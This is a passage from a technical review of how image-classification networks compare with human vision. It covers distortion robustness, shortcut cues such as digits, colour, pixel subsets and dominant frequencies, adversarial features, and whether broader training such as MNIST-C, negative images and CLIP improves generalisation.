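This is good evidence against a slow build-up during the school years, but even a four-year-old has spent thousands of hours watching objects move and change, and it is unclear how many images that experience equals. The researchers also used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. This was a sensible way to keep children motivated, but it favoured people over networks.

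The kind of early experience may matter as well as the amount. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that imitated how human sight develops. The images began blurred, low in contrast and almost colourless, and gradually became clearer over a simulated 25 years. As test images became more blurred, a ResNet-50 trained this way stayed close to human accuracy, while the accuracy of one trained in the usual way fell sharply.

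That network had trained on blurred images, so its success with blur doesn't show that it can handle a new distortion. But it had not trained on added noise, and it was still about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on the noisiest images. The contrast part of the training schedule, which deleted weak frequency components, helped most, while blur or colour changes alone did little against noise. Lu and colleagues compared the networks directly with people only on blur, so the study doesn't show that the networks were as accurate as people on noise.

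### Performance and competence

A network might also have learned what objects look like but be unable to show it in a particular test. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between what a system knows (competence) and what it does (performance). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one that rests on a surface. They may understand that unsupported objects fall, but drop things because they can't control their hands well.

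Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer: give machines human limitations, give people machine limitations, or adapt the task to each. Geirhos and colleagues gave people machine limitations by restricting them to 16 answers and a brief look at each picture. They did not give the networks human limitations such as those of the eye, so the networks received every pixel exactly.

Given the size of the pictures, this could matter for noise. In the uniform-noise experiment, each picture was 256 pixels across and spanned 3 degrees of a person's view, so the finest possible pattern, alternating from one pixel to the next, had about 43 cycles per degree. According to Lu and colleagues, normal 20/20 vision can resolve about 450 cycles across 15 degrees, or 30 per degree. Pixel noise spreads its energy evenly over all the waves in a picture, and about 60% of those waves are finer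 than 30 cycles per degree. An eye with exactly 20/20 vision would therefore remove over half of the noise energy but little of the photograph's, and a sharper eye would remove less.

This supports Firestone's suggestion that networks with human-like eyesight might handle noise better. But it can't explain why people also beat the networks on rotated pictures and on strongly blurred ones, which contain hardly any fine detail for the eye to remove.

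Networks may also be limited by how they choose their answers. A network that labels every noisy picture a bottle may still contain some information about the real object. Geirhos and colleagues made a ResNet-50 pick answers at random according to its probabilities, adjusted so that its answers were as varied as people's. With mild noise, its accuracy fell below 10%, compared with about 75% for people. But choosing at random adds errors, so a better test would subtract the network's general bias toward "bottle" from its score for that category and then choose the category with the highest score.

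Funke and colleagues show that an apparent difference between people and networks can disappear when the task is adapted to the network. An earlier experiment had reduced photographs to the smallest crops that people could still recognise. Cropping them slightly further lowered the share of correct answers by an average of 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for machines. When Funke and colleagues instead used the smallest crops that a network could recognise, the network's drop was 0.99. The network needed different details from people, but it also failed abruptly without them.

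Firestone also gives an example of a difference that seemed to survive a fair test. Nine convolutional networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, and for one such problem even a million training examples didn't help. But a larger network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, reached high accuracy on this kind of problem when Funke and colleagues later trained it on 28,000 examples. So a chance score may reflect a particular network and its training rather than convolutional networks in general.

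Some differences remain when people take the same test. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it scored 99.95% on new images, compared with 88.4% for people. All the lines in these images were black on grey. When they changed the colour of the lines, the network's accuracy fell nearly to chance, while people scored 90.5% on white lines. Like the digit networks that failed on negatives, this one had come to depend on something irrelevant to the task. Funke and colleagues think the network probably solves the task differently from people, but add that the failure doesn't prove it lacks the concept of a closed outline.

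Most of these objections concern the gap between people and networks. They matter much less for the finding that training on one type of noise does not carry over to another, because there Geirhos and colleagues compared networks that had the same architecture, input and 16 possible answers but different training. One network scored above 70% on a type of noise where another scored close to chance, and neither human eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers can explain that difference.

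### Similar accuracy, different errors

*LAION-C* (2025) reports that the best models now match or beat the accuracy of the best human observers on most of its new distortions. Models and people can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes.

Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, used the 2018 data to measure how unevenly people and networks confuse pairs of categories, such as by calling cats dogs more often than they call dogs cats. People showed some imbalance in 71% of possible pairs, but the average difference within those pairs was only 4.2 percentage points. Networks showed imbalance in 54% of pairs, with an average difference of 14.1 points. Networks tended to send many of their errors to a few categories, and those categories changed from one distortion to another.

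Networks trained on a single distortion had an average difference of 3.0 points, even smaller than people's, but showed imbalances in only 50% of pairs. Although they were more accurate than people overall, their errors followed a different pattern. This may be partly because any imbalance counts, however small, and a system that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to produce one. But when Caglar and colleagues adjusted for the number of errors, networks in general still concentrated more of their errors on a single wrong answer than people did.

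## Which cues the networks use: planted cues, pixel subsets and frequency searches

A near-chance score in a transfer table shows that what a network learned from one version doesn't work on another, but not what the network learned. Researchers have tried to find out by planting known cues in training images, cutting photographs down to a few pixels, and searching for the frequencies that a network needs.

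### A digit joined to a photograph

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images 64 pixels high and 32 wide by stacking an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Every image in one class combined a 0 with an automobile, and every image in the other combined a 1 with a truck, so a network could learn to classify them by the digit, the vehicle or both. The vehicle alone is nearly enough, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

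After training, the researchers scrambled one half of each test picture at a time. To scramble the digits, they replaced each picture's digit with a random one and left the photograph unchanged. Each half still looks normal, but a truck now appears with a 0 as often as with a 1. This reduces a network that relies on the digits to chance accuracy and doesn't affect one that relies on the vehicles.

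The table shows AUC, which measures how well a network's scores rank one class above the other. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives 0.5 when the classes are equally common.

| Network | Photographs scrambled | Digits scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

All four networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle. Two other pairings of digits and objects gave the same result, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54 when the digits were scrambled. Scrambling the photographs hardly changed the networks' scores, so a network was about as confident when the vehicle contradicted the digit as when it agreed.

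The transfer ratio from the original pictures to those with scrambled digits is about 0, even though every test picture still contains an intact vehicle that a network could have learned to recognise.

### Simplicity bias

Shah and colleagues attribute the result to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. A feature that is negative for one class and positive for the other needs one piece, while a feature along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

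On artificial data with one simple feature and many complicated ones, networks relied entirely on the simple feature, even when there were 249 complicated ones. Without the simple feature, networks reached 100% accuracy using the complicated ones, so they could learn these features but didn't when an easier one was available.

The bias persisted even when it lowered accuracy. In another dataset, noise limited the simple feature to 95% accuracy, while each of the 49 complicated features allowed 100%. Fully connected networks scored 94% to 95% on new data, and about 50% after the researchers scrambled the simple feature. The researchers had tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network and kept the best, so poor settings probably don't explain this result.

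They also analyzed networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with a one-cut feature, a two-cut feature and many noise features. They proved that after a few training steps, the weights on the one-cut feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the two-cut feature, where d is the total number of features.

The digits are simpler than the vehicles at least in the sense that a linear classifier gets 99.9% of the digits right but only 68.9% of the vehicles. Simplicity is harder to define for the cues within a photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that "feature" has no general definition, so earlier work used partly artificial images, where features are easier to define. The joined pictures therefore show that a network can ignore a cue that would have been nearly sufficient, but not that a network trained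 on ordinary CIFAR-10 ignores the shapes of cats. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that the spurious cues in ordinary photographs are simple.

A cue's contrast matters as well as its simplicity. In Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' stripe experiment, the network ignored a feature that could separate the classes with one cut when that feature was faint, and relied on the more complicated stripes instead. The MNIST digits are both simple and high in contrast, so the joined pictures can't show which property makes networks rely on them.

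### Choosing among equally good cues

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on computer-drawn shapes on a black background. Properties such as size, shape and colour always varied together in the training pictures, so each predicted the label equally well. For example, class 1 might contain small red squares, class 2 medium-sized green triangles and class 3 large blue ellipses. Testing a network on a small blue triangle then shows which cue it learned. A network that relies on size assigns the triangle to class 1, one that relies on shape assigns it to class 2, and one that relies on colour assigns it to class 3.

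The researchers trained a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer (a network that divides the image into patches and compares them). All three relied mainly on colour. When the test labels followed colour, accuracy was close to 100%. When the labels followed another property, the fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3%, which is chance for three classes. The ResNet-20 also relied somewhat on size, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. Ten runs with different starting weights gave much the same ranking, and when the researchers left colour out, size ranked first.

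To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues estimated how complex each cue is. They trained ResNet-20s of different widths to label the pictures by one property and looked for the smallest network with a training error below 1%. That network had about 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. For orientation, even 273,000 weights were not enough. This ranking matches the order in which the ResNet-20 used the cues.

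They argue that many more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. To test this, they took networks that already relied on a particular cue, moved the weights a random distance, and trained them again on pictures where all the cues agreed. Networks that had used colour still used it after retraining, even when the moves were large. Networks that had used shape, size or orientation gradually switched to colour as the moves got larger. The results don't match the order of complexity perfectly, because reliance on shape survived larger moves than reliance on size did.

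These results may not carry over to photographs. Each drawn shape has one flat colour, while a photographed cat has many, so colour may be a more complicated cue in CIFAR-10. The method can also only detect cues that researchers have labelled. In a second experiment, which used photographs of faces, networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. These three cues didn't fully explain the networks' 100% accuracy on pictures where the cues agreed, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

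### Classifying a photograph from 5% of its pixels

Pixel subsets avoid that limitation, because researchers don't have to guess the cue in advance. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for the pixels that support a trained network's answer in ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs:

1. Replace one pixel with the dataset's average colour and record the network's confidence in its original answer. Do this separately for every pixel.
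2. Permanently replace the pixel whose loss reduces confidence the least.
3. Repeat with the remaining pixels until none are left.

For a 32 × 32 picture, this takes 1,024 + 1,023 + … + 1 = 524,800 evaluations of the network. The researchers kept the 5% of pixels that were removed last, about 51, and blanked out the rest. They also made a version that kept a random 5% of the pixels.

| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
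|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | Whole photographs | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |
| Whole photographs | Selected 5% | 92.48% | 94.76% | 93.27% |
| Whole photographs | Random 5% | 9.98% | 10.08% | 10.02% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.49% | 94.96% | 92.60% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.25% | 51.27% | 53.66% |

The second row shows that a network can label its own selected pixels almost as accurately as whole photographs. To test whether the selected patterns worked only for that particular network, Carter and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on the selected pixels of the training images and tested them on the selected pixels of the test images. The new networks did about as well. The researchers conclude that the patterns are in the benchmark itself, because a quirk of one network's weights would not help another network learn to label new images.

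People did much worse. Four participants labelled 100 pictures at three levels of masking, starting with the sparsest. With 5% of the pixels, they averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with roughly 94% for people on whole photographs. They may have used colour to get above chance. They saw no training examples, whereas the new networks trained on 50,000 of these sparse pictures. The pixels therefore mean little to people at first sight, but people might still be able to learn to read them.

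### The selection may give away the answer

The selected pixels may also be so informative because a network that selects pixels to support its own answer can encode that answer in the selection. Suppose someone keeps only the top-left pixel of every cat picture and the bottom-right pixel of every dog picture. The position of the remaining pixel identifies the animal, even if every pixel is the same grey.

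Carter and colleagues also trained each architecture on pixels that another had selected, and their results fit this explanation:

| Pixels selected by | New ResNet-20 | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| VGG-16 | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |

Accuracy depends mostly on which network selected the pixels, and hardly at all on which one learned from them. A ResNet-20 scores 94.88% with pixels that a ResNet-18 selected, but only 92.52% with whole photographs. The whole photographs already contain those pixels, so the improvement probably comes from information that the ResNet-18's selection adds. The researchers based the selection on the network's predicted class instead of the true one, to avoid revealing the labels of misclassified pictures. But the prediction is right about 95% of the time, so revealing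 it helps nearly as much. Training a network on the positions alone, with every selected pixel set to the same colour, could test whether the selection reveals the class.

The random subsets are better evidence about the benchmark, because no network's prediction influenced which pixels were kept. With about 51 random pixels, a network can label half the test pictures correctly, five times the chance rate. Some of this accuracy may come from simple patterns of colour and layout, such as blue at the top of a picture. The accuracy is much lower than 95%, but it still shows that a network can classify many CIFAR-10 pictures correctly without seeing a complete outline.

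Testing a network on pictures with more detail than its training pictures is apparently harmless only when the change is fairly mild. Networks trained on blurred photographs did well on the originals, but networks trained on selected pixels scored only 21% to 42% on whole photographs, and those trained on random pixels scored 26% to 39%. Carter and colleagues point out that a whole photograph is very unlike anything in the pixel-trained networks' training data.

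On ImageNet, the full search would take about four billion evaluations per picture, so the researchers used gradients, which estimate the effect of every pixel at once, and removed 100 pixels at a time. An Inception v3 network trained on the remaining 10% of pixels scored 71.4%, compared with about 77.5% for one trained on whole photographs. Many of the remaining pixels were near the borders. For a pizza, they were mainly on the plate and table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo.

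The pixel locations in these maps depend partly on the search method, so they don't directly show which parts of a picture a network uses. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20's selected pixels clustered along the bottom edge because of how the program broke ties. The gradient method also favoured the edges of CIFAR-10 pictures, while the exhaustive search gave a different map. A picture can contain many sufficient subsets, and each search finds only some of them. Subsets selected for one ResNet-18 also often failed for another that differed only in its training run. The first network classified pictures from its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 25.8% for the second network on the same pixels.

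### Searching for the frequencies a class depends on

Other researchers have looked for small sets of frequencies instead of pixels. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, began with artificial images whose classes differed in their frequencies. They divided the spectrum into four bands and gave one class frequencies from a single band. A ResNet-18 learned that class first whether the band was the coarsest or the finest. This result, like the margins that moved with the frequency flip, suggests that the data largely determine which frequencies a network uses.

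They then studied ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time from the test images and measured how much the network's loss increased. The 5% of frequencies with the largest effect formed the class's "dominant frequency map". To check whether these frequencies acted as a shortcut, they filtered all the test images to keep only those frequencies and looked at two rates:

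- The true positive rate is the share of the class's own images that the network still labels correctly.
- The false positive rate is the share of other images that the network wrongly assigns to the class.

If both are high, the frequencies are enough for the network to predict that class, even when the object isn't there. Siamese cats and container ships were two such classes. The retained frequencies sometimes corresponded to textures and sometimes to shapes.

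Removing frequencies one at a time has a weakness. If two waves carry the same information, removing either makes little difference because the other remains, so the search can miss both. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, therefore tested groups of frequencies together. Their search works from coarse to fine:

1. Divide the spectrum into large square patches and draw many random sets, each containing 60% of the patches.
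2. Filter a sample of training images with each set, so that only those frequencies remain, and measure the network's loss for every class.
3. Keep the sets with the lowest loss for each class.
4. Divide the surviving sets into smaller patches and repeat.

For ImageNet, the search has six stages, with patches shrinking from 56 × 56 to 2 × 2 coefficients. Each stage keeps 60% of what is left, so the final set contains 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%, of the spectrum. The search took 220 hours for all 1,000 classes, compared with an estimated 8,500 for the older method. On ImageNet-10 it found strong shortcuts for six classes, while the older method found two.

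In the 2025 study, a shortcut class is one whose true positive rate on the filtered images exceeds a threshold t. At t = 0.9, the only such class for ResNet-18 was "window screen". The network correctly classified 66% of the ordinary pictures of window screens and 94% of the filtered ones.

That result is hard to interpret because this definition leaves out the false positive rate. Keeping only a few frequencies can cover any picture with a regular pattern that looks like a window screen. If the network classified every filtered picture as a window screen, the true positive rate would be 100%, but the frequencies would give no information about what each picture showed. Even a low false positive rate would not show that the cue is spurious, because the retained frequencies might contain the object's real outline.

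The researchers compared shortcut classes with other classes for two ResNets and two transformers. The shortcut classes did better on ordinary test images, on newly collected ones, and on images with noise, blur or simulated weather, all of which preserve much of the texture. They also did better under a simple adversarial attack. The two groups were about equal on hand-drawn sketches, and the shortcut classes did worse on artistic renditions such as paintings, cartoons and toys. The networks had low accuracy on renditions filtered to keep only the dominant frequencies, which suggests that the useful texture was missing.

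A network that relies on these frequencies can still learn other things. CCT, a compact transformer, showed the most shortcut learning of the four networks. Its accuracy was almost the same as ResNet-50's on ordinary ImageNet pictures (80.6% against 80.1%), but much higher on corrupted ones (57.7% against 48.9%).

The comparison between classes shows only a correlation. Classes with a distinctive texture may be easier to recognise in photographs for other reasons, and artists may alter some kinds of object more than others. Showing that the frequencies cause the difference would require adding or removing a class's shortcut during training and comparing the resulting networks on renditions.

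### Texture, size and position

The findings on frequency shortcuts fit a 2019 claim by Geirhos and colleagues that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased toward texture. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks tended to classify these pictures by texture, and people by shape. Burgert and colleagues re-examined the claim in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They suppressed shape, texture or colour, compared the effects on people and networks, and concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Both results can be right, because pictures with conflicting cues test which cue a network follows, while suppression tests how much it depends on each. Neither method isolates a cue perfectly, because an elephant's skin contains small outlines and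 smoothing away texture can also damage an object's edges.

Size and position can matter too. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and pasted the objects at different sizes into the centre or top right corner of either their original background or a random one from another photograph. When the object was 112 pixels wide in a 224-pixel picture, a ready-made ResNet-50 scored 72.4% in the centre and 70.2% in the corner on the original background, and about 56% in both places on a random one. At 56 pixels, the scores were 45.8% and 36.7% on the original background but only 11.8% and 6.8% on a random one. Size mattered more than position, and the background mattered most when the object was small. ImageNet objects are usually near the centre and fill about half the picture on average, so the network's training images included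 few small objects in corners. But shrinking an object also removes detail, so the lower scores don't show that the network used size itself as a cue. The study also tested only one off-centre position, and its rectangular cut-outs could look unnatural against a new background.

### Can a truly predictive feature be spurious?

Carter and colleagues call the patterns in their sparse pictures spurious but also statistically valid, because they predict labels on new test images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, take the predictive value of such patterns more seriously. They study adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. They argue that these changes often work because they alter features that do help predict the label.

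For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to every image x. The feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an adversary has made the most damaging permitted change δ to each image:

average of the smallest y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Suppose a faint pattern gives f = +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. The first average is 1, so the feature predicts the label perfectly. If an imperceptible change can shift f by 2 in either direction, an adversary can flip the sign of f for every image. The second average is then −1, so the feature is useful but not robust.

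To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled. They picked a random target class for each photograph, changed the photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A photograph of a dog might now have the label "cat". The visible object no longer predicts the label, so a new network has to learn mostly from the faint changes. Networks trained on this set still labelled unaltered test photographs with good accuracy, so the faint changes must resemble something that distinguishes real cats from real dogs in the original dataset.

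In the reverse experiment, they built training images that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was much harder to fool.

On this view, a network that uses invisible features has solved the task it was given, and those features seem spurious only because of the limits of human vision. Training rewards correct labels, and it doesn't favour ears and tails over an equally predictive pattern that people can't see.

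The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial change works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Nakkiran, constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit useful features. People can also sometimes make sense of adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed what label a computer would give such images, and they did well above chance on most of them. The paper still accepts the main finding, that the features help predict labels on natural data and aren't just an accident of one training set.

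A better objection is that a feature is useful only relative to a particular distribution of images, because the definitions take their averages over that distribution. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs. Dermatologists had put a ruler beside a mark when they already suspected cancer, so the ruler predicted the diagnosis, and would also have done so in held-out photographs from the same clinics. But a ruler would be no help with a mark that no dermatologist had examined, so the task defined by the training set was different from the one people wanted the classifier to solve.

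A feature is spurious here if it depends on how someone collected the data. That has little to do with whether the feature is visible, since people can easily see the rulers but not the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found.

Testing on a new collection can help detect such features. Carter and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 photographs that other researchers had selected in much the same way as the original ones. Networks trained on whole photographs kept 90% to 93% of their above-chance accuracy, while those trained on random pixels kept only 71% to 74%. The sparse patterns mostly carried over, but less well. Part of the extra loss may come from the new pictures being harder, which could hurt a weak classifier more than a strong one. Both sets also come from the same larger image collection, so both could contain traces of how that collection was made.

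## Whether broader training removes the failure

When training on more kinds of images improves a network, the network has learned something more general than how to handle those particular versions only if the improvement spreads to other versions or other objects. Jo and Bengio tested their combined network only on versions it had trained on, so their results don't show whether the improvement spreads. In the noise experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, training on eight distortions barely improved performance on a ninth.

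### Leaving out one corruption of MNIST

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) repeated the leave-one-out test with 31 alterations of handwritten digits, including noise, blur, fog, rotation, lines drawn across the digit, and negatives. They trained a small convolutional network on ordinary MNIST, then trained it further on altered digits.

| Further training | Tested on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
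| None | Each alteration | 90.4% |
| The other 30 alterations | The one left out | 91.7% |
| All 31 alterations | Each alteration | 98.0% |

Training on 30 alterations closed only 1.3 points of the gap, about a sixth of the 7.6 points that direct training closed. This is more surprising because many of the alterations are similar to others on the list. There are five kinds of blur, for example, so a network that had never trained on zoom blur had still trained on the other four.

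The average could hide large gains on some alterations and losses on others. The transfer ratio was already about 0.91 before any further training, so most of the alterations were mild compared with a frequency flip or a negative. Mu and Gilmer describe the remaining gap as a gap to human performance, but they checked that the digits were readable by looking at them and did not measure how well people label them.

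Networks trained on adversarial images in earlier studies made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary network on the 15 alterations in the final benchmark. One of them was known to treat each pixel as either black or white, depending on which side of mid-grey it fell. This removes small changes to MNIST digits, because nearly all their pixels are already close to black or white. But this method would fail if fog or extra brightness pushed the background past mid-grey.

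### Leaving out one class of negatives

In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018) left out objects instead of alterations. They first trained the same small VGG network in three ways and tested each version on ordinary images and negatives.

| Training images | MNIST | MNIST negatives | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
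| Originals | 99.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 38.7% |
| Originals and negatives | 99.5% | 99.5% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| Originals and mislabelled negatives | 99.5% | 0% | 75.4% | 4.2% |

In the last row, the researchers moved the label of every negative to the next class, so a negative of an automobile was labeled a bird. The network learned this too, and gave new CIFAR-10 negatives the shifted label 75.7% of the time. Depending on its training data, a network with this architecture can therefore learn to treat a negative as the same object or as a different one, with little effect on its accuracy on ordinary images.

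Next, they trained networks on all the originals plus the negatives of nine classes, and tested them on negatives of the tenth. They repeated this for every class and averaged the results.

| Network | Originals only | With negatives of nine other classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 28.3% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional, no batch normalisation | 12.2% | 0% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 8% | 0% |
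| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 38.7% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, no batch normalisation | 21.4% | 15.6% |

Batch normalisation rescales the inputs to each layer so that they have a fixed mean and variance within each batch of training images. The convolutional networks that used it could apply what they had learned from negatives of nine classes to the tenth, but the extra training made the networks without it worse.

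The scores of 0% probably come from a spurious cue that the researchers created by leaving a class out of the negatives. If no negative in the training set is a 9, then a dark digit on a light background is perfect evidence that the digit isn't a 9, and a network that learns this will never label a negative as a 9. So adding variety to a training set can also add a shortcut, if the variety is unevenly spread across the classes.

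The CIFAR-10 gain is less complete than it looks. Hosseini and colleagues tested the left-out class on negatives of training images. The network labelled all of the originals correctly but failed on about a quarter of their negatives. For MNIST, the corresponding drop in accuracy is only about 2%.

### Learning about negatives from letters

Training on negatives from one dataset also improved accuracy on negatives from another. notMNIST contains the letters A to J in many typefaces. When the researchers trained a network on ordinary digits together with letters and their negatives, its accuracy on negative digits rose to 99.8%, although it had not trained on any negative digits. It made no difference whether the letters had their own ten labels or shared the digits' labels, with A counted as 0.

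Accuracy on negative digits depended heavily on the number of negative letters in the training set. It fell from 28.3% to 0% with 10 to 100 negative letters, but reached 99% with 10,000. Letters and digits had separate labels in this experiment, so a network could have learned from the first few negatives that anything dark on light is a letter. That rule remains correct on the training set however many negative letters are added, but with the larger set the network apparently learned to process a negative much like its original.

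Some direct evidence of this comes from inside a network trained with negative images of the digits 0 to 8. By the second convolutional layer, its output for a negative image of a 9 was already similar to its output for an ordinary 9. The network learned from examples the same kind of insensitivity that Le and Kayal built into the first layer by hand.

Most of the benefit also remains when the order of training changes. A network trained first on letters and their negatives, then on ordinary digits alone, scored 95.4% on negative digits. When the negative letters had the wrong labels in the first stage, the score was only about 30%, no better than without negative letters. Random noise images and their negatives didn't help either. A network seems to need examples in which a recognisable pattern keeps its label when the contrast reverses.

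A negative image preserves more than shape, so the result does not establish the "shape bias" that Hosseini and colleagues describe. Fur, scales and brickwork keep their fine patterns when light and dark are swapped, so a network could recognise negatives by texture. The networks learned to ignore the direction of contrast, which is much more specific than learning what objects look like.

This helps reconcile their result with that of Mu and Gilmer. A network that has learned to handle one alteration can often handle it on objects it has seen only unaltered. But this does little for a different alteration, because the two may require unrelated adjustments. For example, learning to ignore whether a digit is lighter or darker than its background doesn't help a network classify blurred digits.

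### Penalising cues from small patches

Another approach keeps the training images unchanged but limits what a network can learn from them. Wang and colleagues developed such a method in their 2019 study of greyscale, negative and filtered CIFAR-10. They reasoned that a small patch shows colour and texture but not an object's overall structure. If no patch predicts the label by itself, the network should have to combine information from across the picture.

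The method adds a second, much smaller classifier to the network. It works as follows:

1. The first layer turns an image into a grid, with a list of numbers at each position that describes the small patch around it.
2. The small classifier tries to predict the image's label from the list at one position. It uses the same weights at every position.
3. Training adjusts the small classifier to make its predictions as accurate as possible.
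4. At the same time, training adjusts the main network to label whole images correctly and make the small classifier fail.

The main network therefore minimises

loss on whole images − λ × average loss of the patch classifier,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The minus sign means that the main network gains when the patch classifier does badly. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way for 250 passes through the images and then with the penalty for another 150.

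The table compares it with an ordinary ResNet-50, which scores about 92% on unaltered photographs. The last column shows a variant with a more powerful, three-layer patch classifier.

| Test version of CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | With penalty | Stronger patch classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 87.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| Negative | 62.8% | 66.2% | 67.6% |
| Random frequency mask | 43.0% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
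| Low-pass (radial mask) | 62.4% | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| Average | 63.9% | 66.3% | 66.5% |

Most of the gains are small. The best variant raises the average by 2.6 points, but the ordinary network's average is 28 points below its score on unaltered photographs. The largest single gain is 4.8 points, on negatives. A variant with larger patches gains only 0.3 points on average, and one that applies the penalty to the second layer loses a point. The table has no error bars, so gains of around a point could be due to chance.

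The patch classifier's accuracy suggests why the method doesn't achieve more. Before the penalty, the classifier predicted the correct label for about 20% of patches on ordinary test images, twice the chance rate. The penalty reduced this to about 15%. Single patches at this level were weak cues even before the penalty, so a network that relied on texture must have been combining many of them, which the penalty doesn't prevent. On colour-altered images the patch classifier scored about 5%, half the chance rate, so local colour was misleading there. This fits the larger gain on negatives than on greyscale pictures.

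Wang and colleagues also collected ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of 50,000 black-and-white drawings, 50 for each ImageNet class. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs labelled 12.0% of them correctly, and further training with the penalty raised this to 13.1%. After the further training, the network correctly labelled 1,617 drawings it had previously got wrong, but mislabelled 1,098 it had previously got right.

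### CLIP and training on the web

Within two years, OpenAI's CLIP scored above 40% on the same drawings. It was trained on a much larger and more varied collection of 400 million images and their captions from the internet. It has an image network and a text network, which learn to give matching pictures and captions similar outputs. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short description of each class and picks the closest. It can do this "zero-shot", meaning without training on the dataset in question.

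CLIP's broad training did not make it reliable on MNIST. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, report that zero-shot CLIP labelled only 88% of the handwritten digits correctly. Logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest methods in machine learning, does better. When the researchers searched CLIP's training data, they found almost no images resembling MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation, and that its approach is to try to avoid the problem by training on so much data that every test is "effectively in-distribution".

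The comparison puts CLIP at a slight disadvantage, because logistic regression learns from thousands of labelled MNIST digits and CLIP had none. CLIP's 88% accuracy is still far above chance, and compared with the 99.5% of a network trained on MNIST, it gives a transfer ratio of about 0.87. CLIP therefore learned something about digits that carries over to unfamiliar handwriting, though less than one might expect from 400 million images.

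This left open whether CLIP's success on drawings had the same explanation. CLIP's training images include drawings, cartoons and paintings, while ImageNet consists mostly of photographs. A high score on ImageNet-Sketch could mean that CLIP can recognise objects in an unfamiliar style, or just that it had seen similar drawings in training.

### Removing similar pictures

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by removing pictures from the training data. They started with about 200 million pictures from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, with duplicates already removed. They added ImageNet's training set and measured the similarity between pictures by comparing an existing CLIP network's outputs for them.

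For each test drawing, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet and removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the drawing. For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million pictures. The remaining collection was still very large, but no closer to the test drawings than ImageNet is. They then trained a new CLIP from scratch on it.

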